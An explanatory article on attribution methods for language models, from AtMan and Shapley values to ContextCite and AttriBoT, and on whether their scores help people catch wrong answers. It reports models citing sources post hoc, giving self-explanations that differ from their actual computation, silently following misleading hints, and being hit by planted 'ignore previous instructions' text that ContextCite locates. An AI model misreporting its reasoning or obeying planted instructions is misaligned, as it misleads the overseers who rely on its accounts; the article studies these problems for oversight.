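# Input attribution for language models, and whether it helps people correct them

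## What it means for an answer to rely on part of the input

Input attribution explains a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. Each score measures how much the output depended on a particular word, sentence or document, so a score near zero means that the output would have been much the same without it. Researchers developed most attribution methods for classifiers, which sort an input into one of a few categories, and later adapted them to the large language models behind chatbots and search assistants. A saliency map shows the scores as colour over the text. When the method scores passages or sentences supplied to the model in order to explain a statement in its answer, it is usually called context attribution.

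People hope that seeing which parts of the input an answer relied on will help them notice when it relied on the wrong ones, and overrule it. This hope is greatest for close decisions, where a slightly different input would have changed the model's answer. It combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others: that the scores describe the model accurately, that people make better decisions with them, and that people feel better informed. The third is probably the easiest to achieve, and it is poor evidence for the other two.

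### How a language model writes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. A 200-token answer takes 200 of these rounds, and in each one the model's input is the user's prompt plus everything generated so far.

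The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the separate probabilities, so "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a long answer the product becomes too small for a computer to store, so programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead (Jurafsky and Martin 2026, *N-gram Language Models*): −0.82 plus −0.26 makes −1.08. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and the further below zero it is, the less likely the text. Equal differences in log-probability correspond to equal ratios of probability, so a fall of 0.69 means that the probability halved, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The fall in log-probability is therefore a useful measure of how much less likely an answer becomes when somebody removes one part of the input (the leave-one-out score).

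### Four things that pass for an explanation

Suppose a model receives the question "What is the capital of Germany?" together with a document of three numbered sentences:

1. The capital of Germany is Berlin.
2. Berlin has the best night-life.
3. Hamburg has the largest port.

The model answers "Berlin [1]" and, when the user asks how it got there, replies that the first sentence gave the answer. The first two sentences come from an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and putting them into the prompt for the model to answer from.

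Sentence 1 is a supporting passage because it backs up the answer. Support is a relation between two pieces of text, so anyone can check it without running the model. Reading the texts can't show whether the answer depended on sentence 1, because the model can also produce "Berlin" from what it learned in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Berlin" has a probability of 0.98 with the document and 0.96 without it. The log-probability falls by only 0.02, so the answer hardly depended on the document. If the question had been about the mayor of a small village, deleting the sentence that names her might have lowered the probability from 0.98 to 0.05, a fall of about 3 in log-probability. The support is equally good in both cases. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the cited document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

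The model generates the "[1]" like the rest of the answer, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the source of the word "Berlin". Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model answers from its training and then cites whatever passage seems to fit. They estimated that up to 57% of citations were of this kind, but their test had no control condition. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added the control in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They took four consecutive words from a model's answer, pasted them onto a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, and asked again. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model had named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary instead. Citations moved for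 about 14% to 15% of cited sentences on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9% on a third, and 3% on questions answered from web pages.

The experiment shows that a small change to the input can move a citation. It does not measure which passage the answer depended on, and the pasted words did put the actor's name into the cartoon passage. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) swapped a model's internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one. The decision to cite depended heavily on a match between a name in the question and the same name in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that citing and answering can rely on partly separate processes. Both experiments used small models, of seven and eight billion parameters.

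A model's own account of its reasons is also generated text, and it can differ from the computation that produced the answer. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

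Such accounts are useful but sometimes misleading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models to see whether a model's explanation of one decision helped other models predict its decision on a slightly different case. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to a wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Someone who saw only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt that GPT-5.2 was following the principle.

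Omissions are even harder to spot. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) collected 10,506 cases in which open-weight models followed a misleading hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of them, the model didn't mention the hint in either its answer or the reasoning text it generated beforehand.

### Faithful and plausible

Each of these is a local explanation, meaning that it explains one output for one input. Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, distinguishes this from explaining the model as a whole. A local explanation that is correct for one input can be misleading about another.

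Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will go wrong for some inputs.

Readers can find a false explanation convincing because they can compare it only with their own idea of a good reason. Highlighting on "The capital of Germany is Berlin" looks right because a person would have used that sentence. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. The problem is worse when models explain their own answers in writing. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026)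 argue that training for coherent and helpful text, along with a tendency to agree with the user, produces explanations that match what people expect. They cite studies in which people found these explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong. A faithful explanation can also look absurd. If a stray comma changed an answer, the explanation would point to the comma, and a reviewer would very much want to see it.

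An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what the model relied on. Researchers therefore have to test whether attribution scores are faithful separately from whether they improve people's decisions.

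### Accepting and overriding

A person reviewing a model's output can accept or override it, whether it is right or wrong. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and overriding wrong ones. Trust, by contrast, is an attitude towards the system, and a person in a hurry may accept its advice without trusting it.

*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) gives formulas for yes-or-no decisions. The table applies them to 100 recommendations, of which 70 are right.

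| What the reviewer does | Right, accepted | Wrong, accepted | Right, overridden | Wrong, overridden | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts 70, exactly the right ones | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Accepts 70 at random | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 58 |
| Accepts 70, overrides only right ones | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| Accepts 90 at random | 63 | 27 | 7 | 3 | 66 |

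Three of these reviewers agree with the model equally often, but their results range from 40 to 100, so the rate of agreement alone is a poor measure of decision quality.

Accuracy can also mislead. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a reviewer accepts 70 of its recommendations at random. An explanation then makes the model look more trustworthy, and the reviewer accepts 90 at random instead. Correct decisions rise from 58 to 66, which an experimenter could easily report as a benefit. Yet the reviewer now catches only 3 of the model's 30 mistakes instead of 9, and still does worse than the model alone. Better correction means overriding more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones, and a study has to count the two separately to detect it. Correction is also easier in a yes-or-no setting, because rejecting the wrong option selects the right one, whereas someone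 who rejects a wrong paragraph still has to find out what is true.

### From classifiers to generated text

Most input attribution methods belong to one of two families. Ablation methods remove or suppress part of the input and measure how the output's probability changes. Gradient methods, such as Integrated Gradients, calculate how sensitive the output's score is to a tiny change in each part of the input. According to Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, deletion can leave unnatural text on which the model may behave unusually, and a gradient can be close to zero even for an input that matters.

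Both families need a single number to explain. A classifier supplies one, the log-probability of the category it chose. A text generator supplies a string of words, each picked from what may be tens of thousands of candidates, as *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes, so that "why this word?" often needs completing with "rather than which other?". Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, get a number by holding the original answer fixed. They alter the input and compute the average log-probability that the model now gives to the tokens of that answer:

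S(x) = (1/ℓ) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_ℓ | x, y₁, …, y_ℓ₋₁)]

Here x is the altered input and y₁ to y_ℓ are the answer's ℓ tokens. If the answer is a single token, the average is just that token's log-probability, as with a classifier. When the answer is a paragraph, the average combines claims that may have come from different parts of the input. Some commercial models return text without probabilities, so for those Monteiro Paes and colleagues instead measure how similar the new answer is to the old one. The amount of computation is also an obstacle, because inputs can be many pages long and each altered version requires another run of the model. LIME, an ablation method widely used on classifiers, tries thousands of altered inputs by default.

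Each token a language model generates is an output when the model produces it and an input from then on, so what accounts for a later token depends on whether the earlier generated tokens are counted as inputs. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The preceding French words account for "noir" because they make an adjective likely, but if only the prompt is counted, the answer is "black". When Nguyen allowed any token to receive attribution on 120 factual questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of it and the user's question 25%.

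The confusion matters when someone is looking for the cause of a mistake. A person checking a summary that contains an invented fact may find that the summary's own preceding words get most of the attribution, and conclude that the source document had nothing to do with the error. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. To learn what the document contributed, the person has to hold the generated words fixed and score only the document.

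## Suppressing one word at a time with AtMan

AtMan, short for attention manipulation, scores each word of a prompt by reducing the model's attention to it and measuring how much less likely the answer becomes. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), from the German company Aleph Alpha and academic partners including the Technical University of Darmstadt, presented the method in *ATMAN*. Aleph Alpha built it into its language model, Luminous, in mid-April 2023, according to Scientific American's *New Tool Reveals How AI Makes Decisions*. Anyone could type a prompt into a free online version and see which words had led to the completion. This was an early attempt to offer input attribution to users of a generative model.

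AtMan's developers hoped people would act on what it showed them. Björn Deiseroth told Scientific American that a bank could check whether a credit assessment had relied on skin colour or gender. His co-author Patrick Schramowski said users should check an answer thoroughly if the supplied text had hardly influenced it.

As of 2026, Aleph Alpha still offers AtMan, but probably not for long. The European Open Source AI Index recounts that the company turned away from building its own models in September 2024. A month later it added a second engine, based on the open-source program vLLM, to run other developers' models. Aleph Alpha's *Announcing support for numerous additional open-source models through vLLM-based worker* (2024) does not list AtMan among that engine's features. The older Luminous engine does run it, and Aleph Alpha's *Improvements in AtMan speed* (2024) describes an update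 that made AtMan 2.5 to 6 times faster on that engine. But the company deprecated the Luminous engine in its June 2026 release, Aleph Alpha's *PhariaAI v1.260600.0*, and removal usually follows deprecation. That month's reference guide, Aleph Alpha's *The PhariaInference API*, still included the function that returns AtMan scores. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, reports that the company signed an agreement in September to merge with the Canadian firm Cohere and take its name.

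### How the suppression works

Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token. The layer calculates a score h for each earlier token and gives that token a weight proportional to eʰ, scaled so that the weights add up to 1. Each layer has several attention heads, which do this in parallel with different scores.

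AtMan multiplies one token's attention scores by 0.1 in every head of every layer, before the scores become attention weights. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. They receive about 87%, 12% and 2% of the attention. Suppressing the first token lowers its score to 0.4, and the shares become about 15%, 75% and 10%.

The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the log-probability of the answer.
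2. Suppress one token and run the model again, with the answer held fixed.
3. Record how far the answer's log-probability fell. This is the token's score.
4. Restore the token and go on to the next one.

A prompt of n tokens therefore takes n runs, plus the original one. For the prompt "Ben likes to eat burgers and", AtMan ranked "burgers" as the most influential token for the answer "fries".

Deiseroth and colleagues chose suppression over deletion because it leaves the text intact and so avoids giving the model an unnatural input. In their image tests, hiding tokens completely gave worse results. However, multiplying a negative attention score by a factor such as 0.1 raises it. A score of −3 becomes −0.3, so a token that had little weight in a head receives more attention instead of less. They also tried subtracting a fixed amount from the score, which always lowers the weight. They found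 this more natural in principle, but it worked less well with their remedy for repeated information.

Suppressing a single token often fails when the input contains the same information twice. A model receives a photograph of a panda as a grid of patches, and if one patch is suppressed, the others still show a panda. AtMan therefore compares the tokens' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them when they enter the network. If another token's cosine similarity s to the chosen one is at least 0.7 (1 means the two lists point in the same direction), AtMan suppresses it too, multiplying its scores by 1 − 0.9s. An identical token gets the full factor of 0.1, and one with a similarity of 0.7 gets 0.37.

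This clearly improved the results on images. In a text it should catch a repeated word, but it is unlikely to catch a fact restated in different words, because the comparison takes place before the model has related any word to its neighbours.

### Memory, time and the 2023 benchmarks

Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients work backwards from the answer to the input, so the computer has to keep intermediate results from every layer. In a normal run, it can discard most of them as it goes. Deiseroth and colleagues put the memory for the backward pass at almost twice that of a normal run. On a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, the gradient method they tested ran out of space on larger models and longer inputs, while AtMan needed little more than the model alone. A company could therefore offer explanations on the machines it already uses to serve customers.

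In exchange, AtMan takes longer. Explaining an image took between one and three seconds of computing, roughly ten times as long as the gradient method. The runs are independent, so several machines can share them, and scoring larger pieces of text reduces the number of runs. For an employment contract of about 500 tokens, Deiseroth and colleagues suppressed one phrase at a time and needed only about 50 runs.

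The accuracy figures in the AtMan paper are now mainly of historical interest, partly because they come from GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021. The test used SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and measured how much of the total attribution fell on the words that annotators had marked as the answer. AtMan scored 73.7%, the best gradient method 72.7%, and Integrated Gradients 49.5%. The test also measured agreement with human annotators, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. If GPT-J had answered from its training and ignored the passage, a faithful method would have scored badly.

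### What 1.214 means

Aleph Alpha's documentation page *Explainability* introduces the scores with the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is", which Luminous completed with "cheese".

| | I | am | French | . | My | favourite | food | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "cheese" | 0.829 | −0.246 | 1.214 | 0.445 | 0.193 | 0.766 | 0.790 | −0.010 |

When AtMan suppresses "French", the log-probability of "cheese" falls by 1.214, which makes "cheese" about 30% as likely as before (e^−1.214 ≈ 0.30). The documentation doesn't give the starting probability of "cheese" or the probabilities of competing words, so a reader can't tell whether the original choice was close or whether the model would have written something else without "French".

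The scores also can't be read as shares of a total effect. The eight scores add up to 3.98, but suppressing all eight words at once could lower the log-probability by more or less than that. The scores also don't show why "French" makes "cheese" more likely, because any association between the two comes from the training data, which AtMan doesn't use. Some of the scores look odd too. "I" has a higher score than "food", though few people would have highlighted "I".

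The documentation then changes the prompt to "I am French and a programmer. My favourite food is", and the completion becomes "pizza". "French" now scores −1.025, which means suppressing it makes "pizza" about 2.8 times as likely. Aleph Alpha attributes the completion to the combination of "programmer", "favourite" and "food", which have positive scores. But AtMan suppressed those words one at a time, so it did not measure their combined effect.

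Aleph Alpha makes its strongest claim about a third example. The prompt contains a sentence about Romulus and Remus founding Rome on April 21, 753 BC, along with an instruction to answer from this context. When asked for the month, the model answers "April", and the context scores 0.85. When asked which country Rome is in, it answers "Italy", and the context scores −0.181. Aleph Alpha concludes that "Italy" is a hallucination. But the answer is correct, and the low score indicates that the model did not need the context to produce it. That is useful to know if the model was told to use only the context, but it is not evidence of a mistake. A high score would be just as weak as evidence of truth, because a model can depend heavily on a passage that is false or that it has misread. Schramowski's advice to check such answers is more cautious and easier to defend than calling them hallucinations.

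AtMan can also help change an answer. In an example from Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, Lucas likes soccer and basketball, and the model predicts he will play soccer today. With "soccer" suppressed, it predicts basketball. Schramowski suggested turning off a credit model's attention to gender or origin in the same way. This would not guarantee a fair assessment, because a first name or an address elsewhere in the file can carry much the same information.

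### Two sentences that each suffice

AtMan approximates the leave-one-out score. Let N be the set of all the parts of the input, and let v(S) be the log-probability of the original answer when the model receives only the parts in S. The leave-one-out score of part i is

LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

AtMan suppresses part i, whereas this definition removes it. But both methods change only one part at a time, which causes problems when two parts are redundant.

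Suppose a document has two sentences, A and B, and either is enough for the answer. In this example, let v be the log-odds of the answer, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the log-probability. Say the log-odds are +4 (a probability of 98%) if A, B or both are present, and −4 (a probability of 2%) if neither is. Removing A leaves B, so the log-odds stay at +4 and A scores 0. B scores 0 for the same reason. But removing both would lower the answer's probability from 98% to 2%.

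Each zero is correct, because the answer doesn't depend on A as long as B is there. But the two zeros together don't mean that the document made no difference. Someone using the test from the Rome example would conclude that the model had answered from its training, when the answer came entirely from the document. Documents often repeat facts in summaries, headings and quoted emails, and a search system may well fetch several pages that state the same fact. All the sources of an answer are more likely to score close to zero when the answer is better supported.

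### Averaging over every order

One remedy comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members: let them join one at a time, credit each with the increase on joining, and average over every possible order. Applied to the two sentences, starting from an empty document with log-odds of −4, this gives:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
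| A, then B | 8 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 8 |
| Average | 4 | 4 |

Each sentence has a Shapley value of 4, and the values add up to 8, the full difference between seeing the document and not seeing it. Shapley values always add up to the full difference because, whatever order the sentences are added in, the successive changes sum to the difference between the empty input and the complete one.

For n parts there are n! orders. In |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of them, exactly the parts in S come before part i, so the average can be written as a sum over sets:

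φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets of parts that don't contain i.

Shapley values also have a weakness, because they can't show whether either sentence would do or both are necessary. If the example is changed so that the answer needs both sentences, the log-odds are +4 with A and B together and −4 otherwise. Whichever sentence comes second now adds 8, and the average is again 4 each. Leave-one-out scores separate the two cases, since they are 0 and 0 when either sentence would do and 8 and 8 when both are necessary. This is more useful to somebody who has just found out that A is false, because it shows whether the answer still holds without A. Repetition also dilutes Shapley values. If ten sentences each suffice, each gets 0.8, and a saliency map shows ten faint patches instead of the one bright patch the reader was looking for.

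The greater obstacle is the number of model runs. The formula uses v for every possible set of parts, and n parts have 2ⁿ sets. Twenty sentences require about a million runs and fifty require about 10¹⁵, while leave-one-out scores require 21 and 51.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values from a sample. Its general-purpose version picks sets of parts at random, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula with one coefficient per part. The fit gives most weight to sets that contain nearly all the parts or hardly any. Lundberg and Lee chose the weights so that a fit to all 2ⁿ sets would return the exact values, and a fit to a few thousand returns an approximation. ContextCite also fits a regression to random ablations. Deiseroth and colleagues tried SHAP and the older method LIME on their models and gave up, reporting that they would need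 several hundred thousand runs. Dividing the input more finely requires more runs, so SHAP is more practical for twenty sentences than for a thousand tokens.

### Searching for combinations with JoPA

A reader may need only the few parts of a prompt that together account for the answer, not a score for every part. *JoPA* (joint prompt attribution; Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) searches for these parts directly. Its example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". If either "doctor" or "patient" is deleted, the model can guess it from the other, so both words get low leave-one-out scores, while "his" gets the highest score.

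JoPA looks for the group of k tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original answer. The user sets k in advance, and Chang and colleagues mostly used three. Long prompts contain too many groups to try them all, since even 100 tokens contain 161,700 groups of three. The program therefore calculates a gradient once to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each token, and starts with the k tokens that have the largest values. Then it picks one token inside the group and one outside, favouring large gradients, swaps them and runs the model again. It keeps the swap if the original answer has become less likely and otherwise undoes it.

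Chang and colleagues prove that, given enough time, this search ends with a group that no single swap can improve. That group may not be the best one if the prompt contains redundant sentences. Suppose k is 2, sentences A and B each suffice for the answer, and the search currently holds two unrelated sentences, C and D, which matter a little. Swapping A in for C removes A from the prompt and restores C. Removing A has no effect because B still supplies the answer, and the small effect of removing C is lost. The program therefore rejects the swap and never reaches the group containing both A and B. The starting gradients may not help either, since they come from the complete prompt, where A and B make each other redundant.

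Chang and colleagues tested two seven-billion-parameter models on about 110 prompts from each of three collections. They removed three tokens from each prompt and measured the original answer's average probability per token as a percentage of its value before the removal. On news texts with a Llama 2 model, it fell to 60% when they removed the tokens JoPA chose, but only to 91% when they removed the top leave-one-out tokens. In the other five combinations of model and collection, the drop with JoPA was larger by only 3 to 7 percentage points. Some advantage was likely, because the measure is close to the quantity that JoPA is designed to minimise.

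JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the leave-one-out program it was compared with took 20 to 30 minutes. Most of this gap is probably specific to that program, which generated new text as it ran. Scoring a fixed answer takes only one run of the model per deletion, so a 50-word prompt should need about 50 runs.

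## Removing sentences at random with ContextCite

ContextCite deletes about half of a document's sentences at random, measures how likely the original answer still is, and repeats this with a few dozen different selections. It uses all the results to work out how much each sentence contributed. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method and the term context attribution. Because it removes many sentences at once, ContextCite can detect some of the redundancy that AtMan misses, and it often needs fewer runs than the document has sentences.

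### From random deletions to scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the document into sentences.
2. Toss a fair coin for each sentence, and delete the sentence if the coin lands tails.
3. Run the model on the remaining sentences and the question, with the original answer held fixed, and record the answer's probability p.
4. Convert p to log-odds.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are n results, then fit a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from the selection of sentences.

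For a document of d sentences, the formula is

predicted log-odds = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here v₁ is 1 if the ablation kept the first sentence and 0 if it removed it, and the other v terms work the same way for the other sentences. The weight w₁ is the first sentence's attribution score, and b is the predicted log-odds with no document. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds because a linear formula can produce any number, but a probability must stay between 0 and 1.

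The fit uses the lasso, a form of regression that chooses b and the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

where yᵢ is the measured log-odds in ablation i and ŷᵢ the predicted log-odds. The first part is the prediction error. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and it pushes the weight of a sentence with very little effect to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01.

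ContextCite was tested with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, and 32 were enough for useful scores. In one example, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights, one per sentence, from 32 results. The lasso can approximate them if only a few differ from zero, and in this example two sentences accounted for most of the effect. If k of the d sentences matter, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to k × log d, so a document twice as long needs only a few more if k stays the same.

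A user can also select one statement in a longer answer. ContextCite then holds the preceding part of the answer fixed and scores only the selected words. The same ablations can be reused for every statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues say that 32 ablations take 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. That figure is probably too high for long answers, because scoring a finished answer takes a single run of the model, while generating it takes one run per token.

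### LIME's simple stand-in

The idea of fitting a simple formula to a complicated model comes from LIME, a method for explaining classifiers that Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. A spam filter may be too complicated to describe in full, but a short list of weighted words may predict fairly well how its score for one email changes when some of the words are missing. LIME deletes random selections of words from the email, records the classifier's score each time and fits a sparse linear formula that approximates the classifier near that email. Altered emails that are closer to the original count for more in the fit.

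ContextCite replaces the classifier's score with the probability of a fixed answer and counts every ablation equally. Its formula therefore describes the model's behavior across all selections of sentences, most of which lack about half the document. Removing just one sentence from the full document is a much smaller change, and the formula can mispredict its effect even if it is accurate on average.

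SHAP fits the same kind of formula but weights the ablations differently. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two, ContextCite was better at finding the sentences whose removal most affected the answer, especially with few ablations.

### The two redundant sentences again

In the earlier example, sentences A and B each suffice for the answer, and both have a leave-one-out score of zero. Random deletion produces four equally likely cases:

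| Sentences kept | Actual log-odds | Log-odds predicted by the fitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | −2 |
| A only | +4 | +2 |
| B only | +4 | +2 |
| A and B | +4 | +6 |

When A is present, the log-odds are always +4. When A is missing, B is present half the time, so the log-odds average 0. The difference of 4 is A's weight, and B's weight is 4 for the same reason. The lasso penalty then shrinks both weights to about 3.96. ContextCite has found both sentences, but its predictions are off by 2 in every row because no linear formula can represent the fact that either sentence alone is enough.

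These weights happen to equal the Shapley values, but the two methods diverge when more sentences repeat the same fact:

| Sentences that each suffice | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value | ContextCite weight before shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.016 |

With ten copies, dropping a random half of the document removes all of them in only one ablation out of 1,024, so a set of 32 ablations will usually include no such case. Every run then gives the same log-odds, and every sentence gets a weight of zero. Someone reading the scores could again conclude that the document had no influence. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected trouble when many sources contain the same information. They suggest setting aside a few ablations and checking whether the formula predicts them, but that check will also miss the problem if none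 of the ablations removes all the copies.

Like Shapley values, ContextCite's weights are 4 each when the answer needs both A and B, so they can't distinguish that case from one where either is enough.

Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "he" refers to John. ContextCite may also give the document no credit for a statement that follows from the model's own earlier words. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the age follows from the first sentence, which ContextCite holds fixed. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in conversations with AI agents by tracing a statement to the earlier statements behind it, and then tracing those to their sources. With ContextCite's scoring method and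 a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of true sources found from about 42% to 86%.

### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues test attribution scores by checking whether they predict the effect of deleting sentences. The first test removes the k highest-scoring sentences together and measures how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. A larger fall means the method found more influential sentences. In the example, removing A and B lowers the answer's probability from 98% to 2%, a fall of 4.0 in log-probability. Leave-one-out scores don't distinguish A and B from irrelevant sentences, so using them to choose two sentences might result in removing two that make no difference. For k = 1, however, no method can beat exact leave-one-out scores, by definition.

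The second test, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random ablations. For each one, it adds up the scores of the remaining sentences and treats the sum as a prediction. It then computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the answer's actual probabilities. The correlation is 1 if both put the ablations in the same order. In the example, ContextCite's predictions are proportional to 0, 4, 4 and 8, and the actual probabilities are 2%, 98%, 98% and 98%, so the rank correlation is about 0.82. Because the test compares only the order, it can't show whether a score of 4 is the right size.

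*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists these two tests as the existing ways to check the scores. Both measure faithfulness in a narrow sense, since a method does well on them by predicting the effects of deletion. They suit ContextCite because it learns its weights from deletions.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran the tests on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out scores, gradients, textual similarity and the model's attention weights. Attention weights did nearly as well on Llama 3 but much worse on Phi-3-mini, so a method that works on one model may not work on another.

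The researchers also tested ContextCite on planted instructions, such as a sentence hidden in an article that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions. ContextCite ranked the planted text first in more than 95% of successful attacks. In one apparent miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, into which the researchers had inserted a string designed to cause a refusal. ContextCite instead gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the inserted string, so that sentence was probably the real cause.

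Cohen-Wang and colleagues then tested whether the scores help Llama 3 catch its own wrong answers. The model separated its right answers from its wrong ones better when given only the top-ranked sentences than when given the whole document. A person might also benefit from having less to read, but they didn't test this with people.

### Scoring large pieces before small ones

Leave-one-out scores are easier to interpret than ContextCite's weights, but they require running the model once for each sentence. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) use a set of shortcuts to reduce this computation.

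One shortcut is to reuse earlier results. A language model's intermediate results for a token depend only on the tokens before it, so after deleting the fiftieth sentence, the program can keep its results for the first 49. This halves the computation in theory, and it made the procedure about 1.6 times faster in practice, with almost no change in the scores.

Another option is to delete whole paragraphs first, then examine the sentences of only the most influential ones. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs reduces the number of deletions from 100 to 30, and 20 of those use a text one-fifth as long. On questions that require several Wikipedia articles, a paragraph's score correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores.

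The largest speedup comes from using a smaller model of the same family to score the large model's answer. Scores from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with scores from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even those from a one-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, so that it took about one-thirtieth of the time needed to generate the answer.

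Liu and colleagues judged the methods by how well they picked out the sentences with exceptionally high leave-one-out scores. By this measure, AttriBoT matched ContextCite with a small fraction of the computation. But ContextCite isn't designed to estimate leave-one-out scores, and it should disagree with them on redundant sentences. AttriBoT reproduces the zero scores that leave-one-out gives these sentences. If A and B are in different paragraphs, deleting either paragraph alone has no effect, so AttriBoT may discard both paragraphs before it scores any individual sentences.

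Liu and colleagues also compared the scores with sentences that human annotators had marked as important. The shortcuts reduced agreement with the annotators less than they reduced agreement with the large model's own scores. An approximation can therefore be less faithful to the large model and still look reasonable to a reader.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a similar refinement in MExGen, which scores sentences first, then splits the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words and scores those. This gives finer detail about those sentences without running the model for every word in the document. One version, C-LIME, adapts LIME by removing at most two or three units at a time and using about five to ten model runs per unit.

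The MExGen evaluation measured how far the answer's score fell as up to 20% of the text was removed, starting with the parts each method ranked highest. For Llama 3 on the SQuAD questions, the area under this curve was 56.4 for MExGen with C-LIME, 54.9 for MExGen with leave-one-out scores, and 38.5 for a version of SHAP that used at least as many runs. Leave-one-out scores came close to the more elaborate versions of MExGen on every dataset, so MExGen's advantage over SHAP probably comes largely from how it divides the text.

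### Searching through hundreds of passages

Google's AI Overviews once advised a user to add glue to pizza sauce because the search system had put a joke from Reddit into the model's context. Anyone shown the joke would see what had gone wrong, but a search assistant's context can contain hundreds of passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that narrows these passages down to a few.

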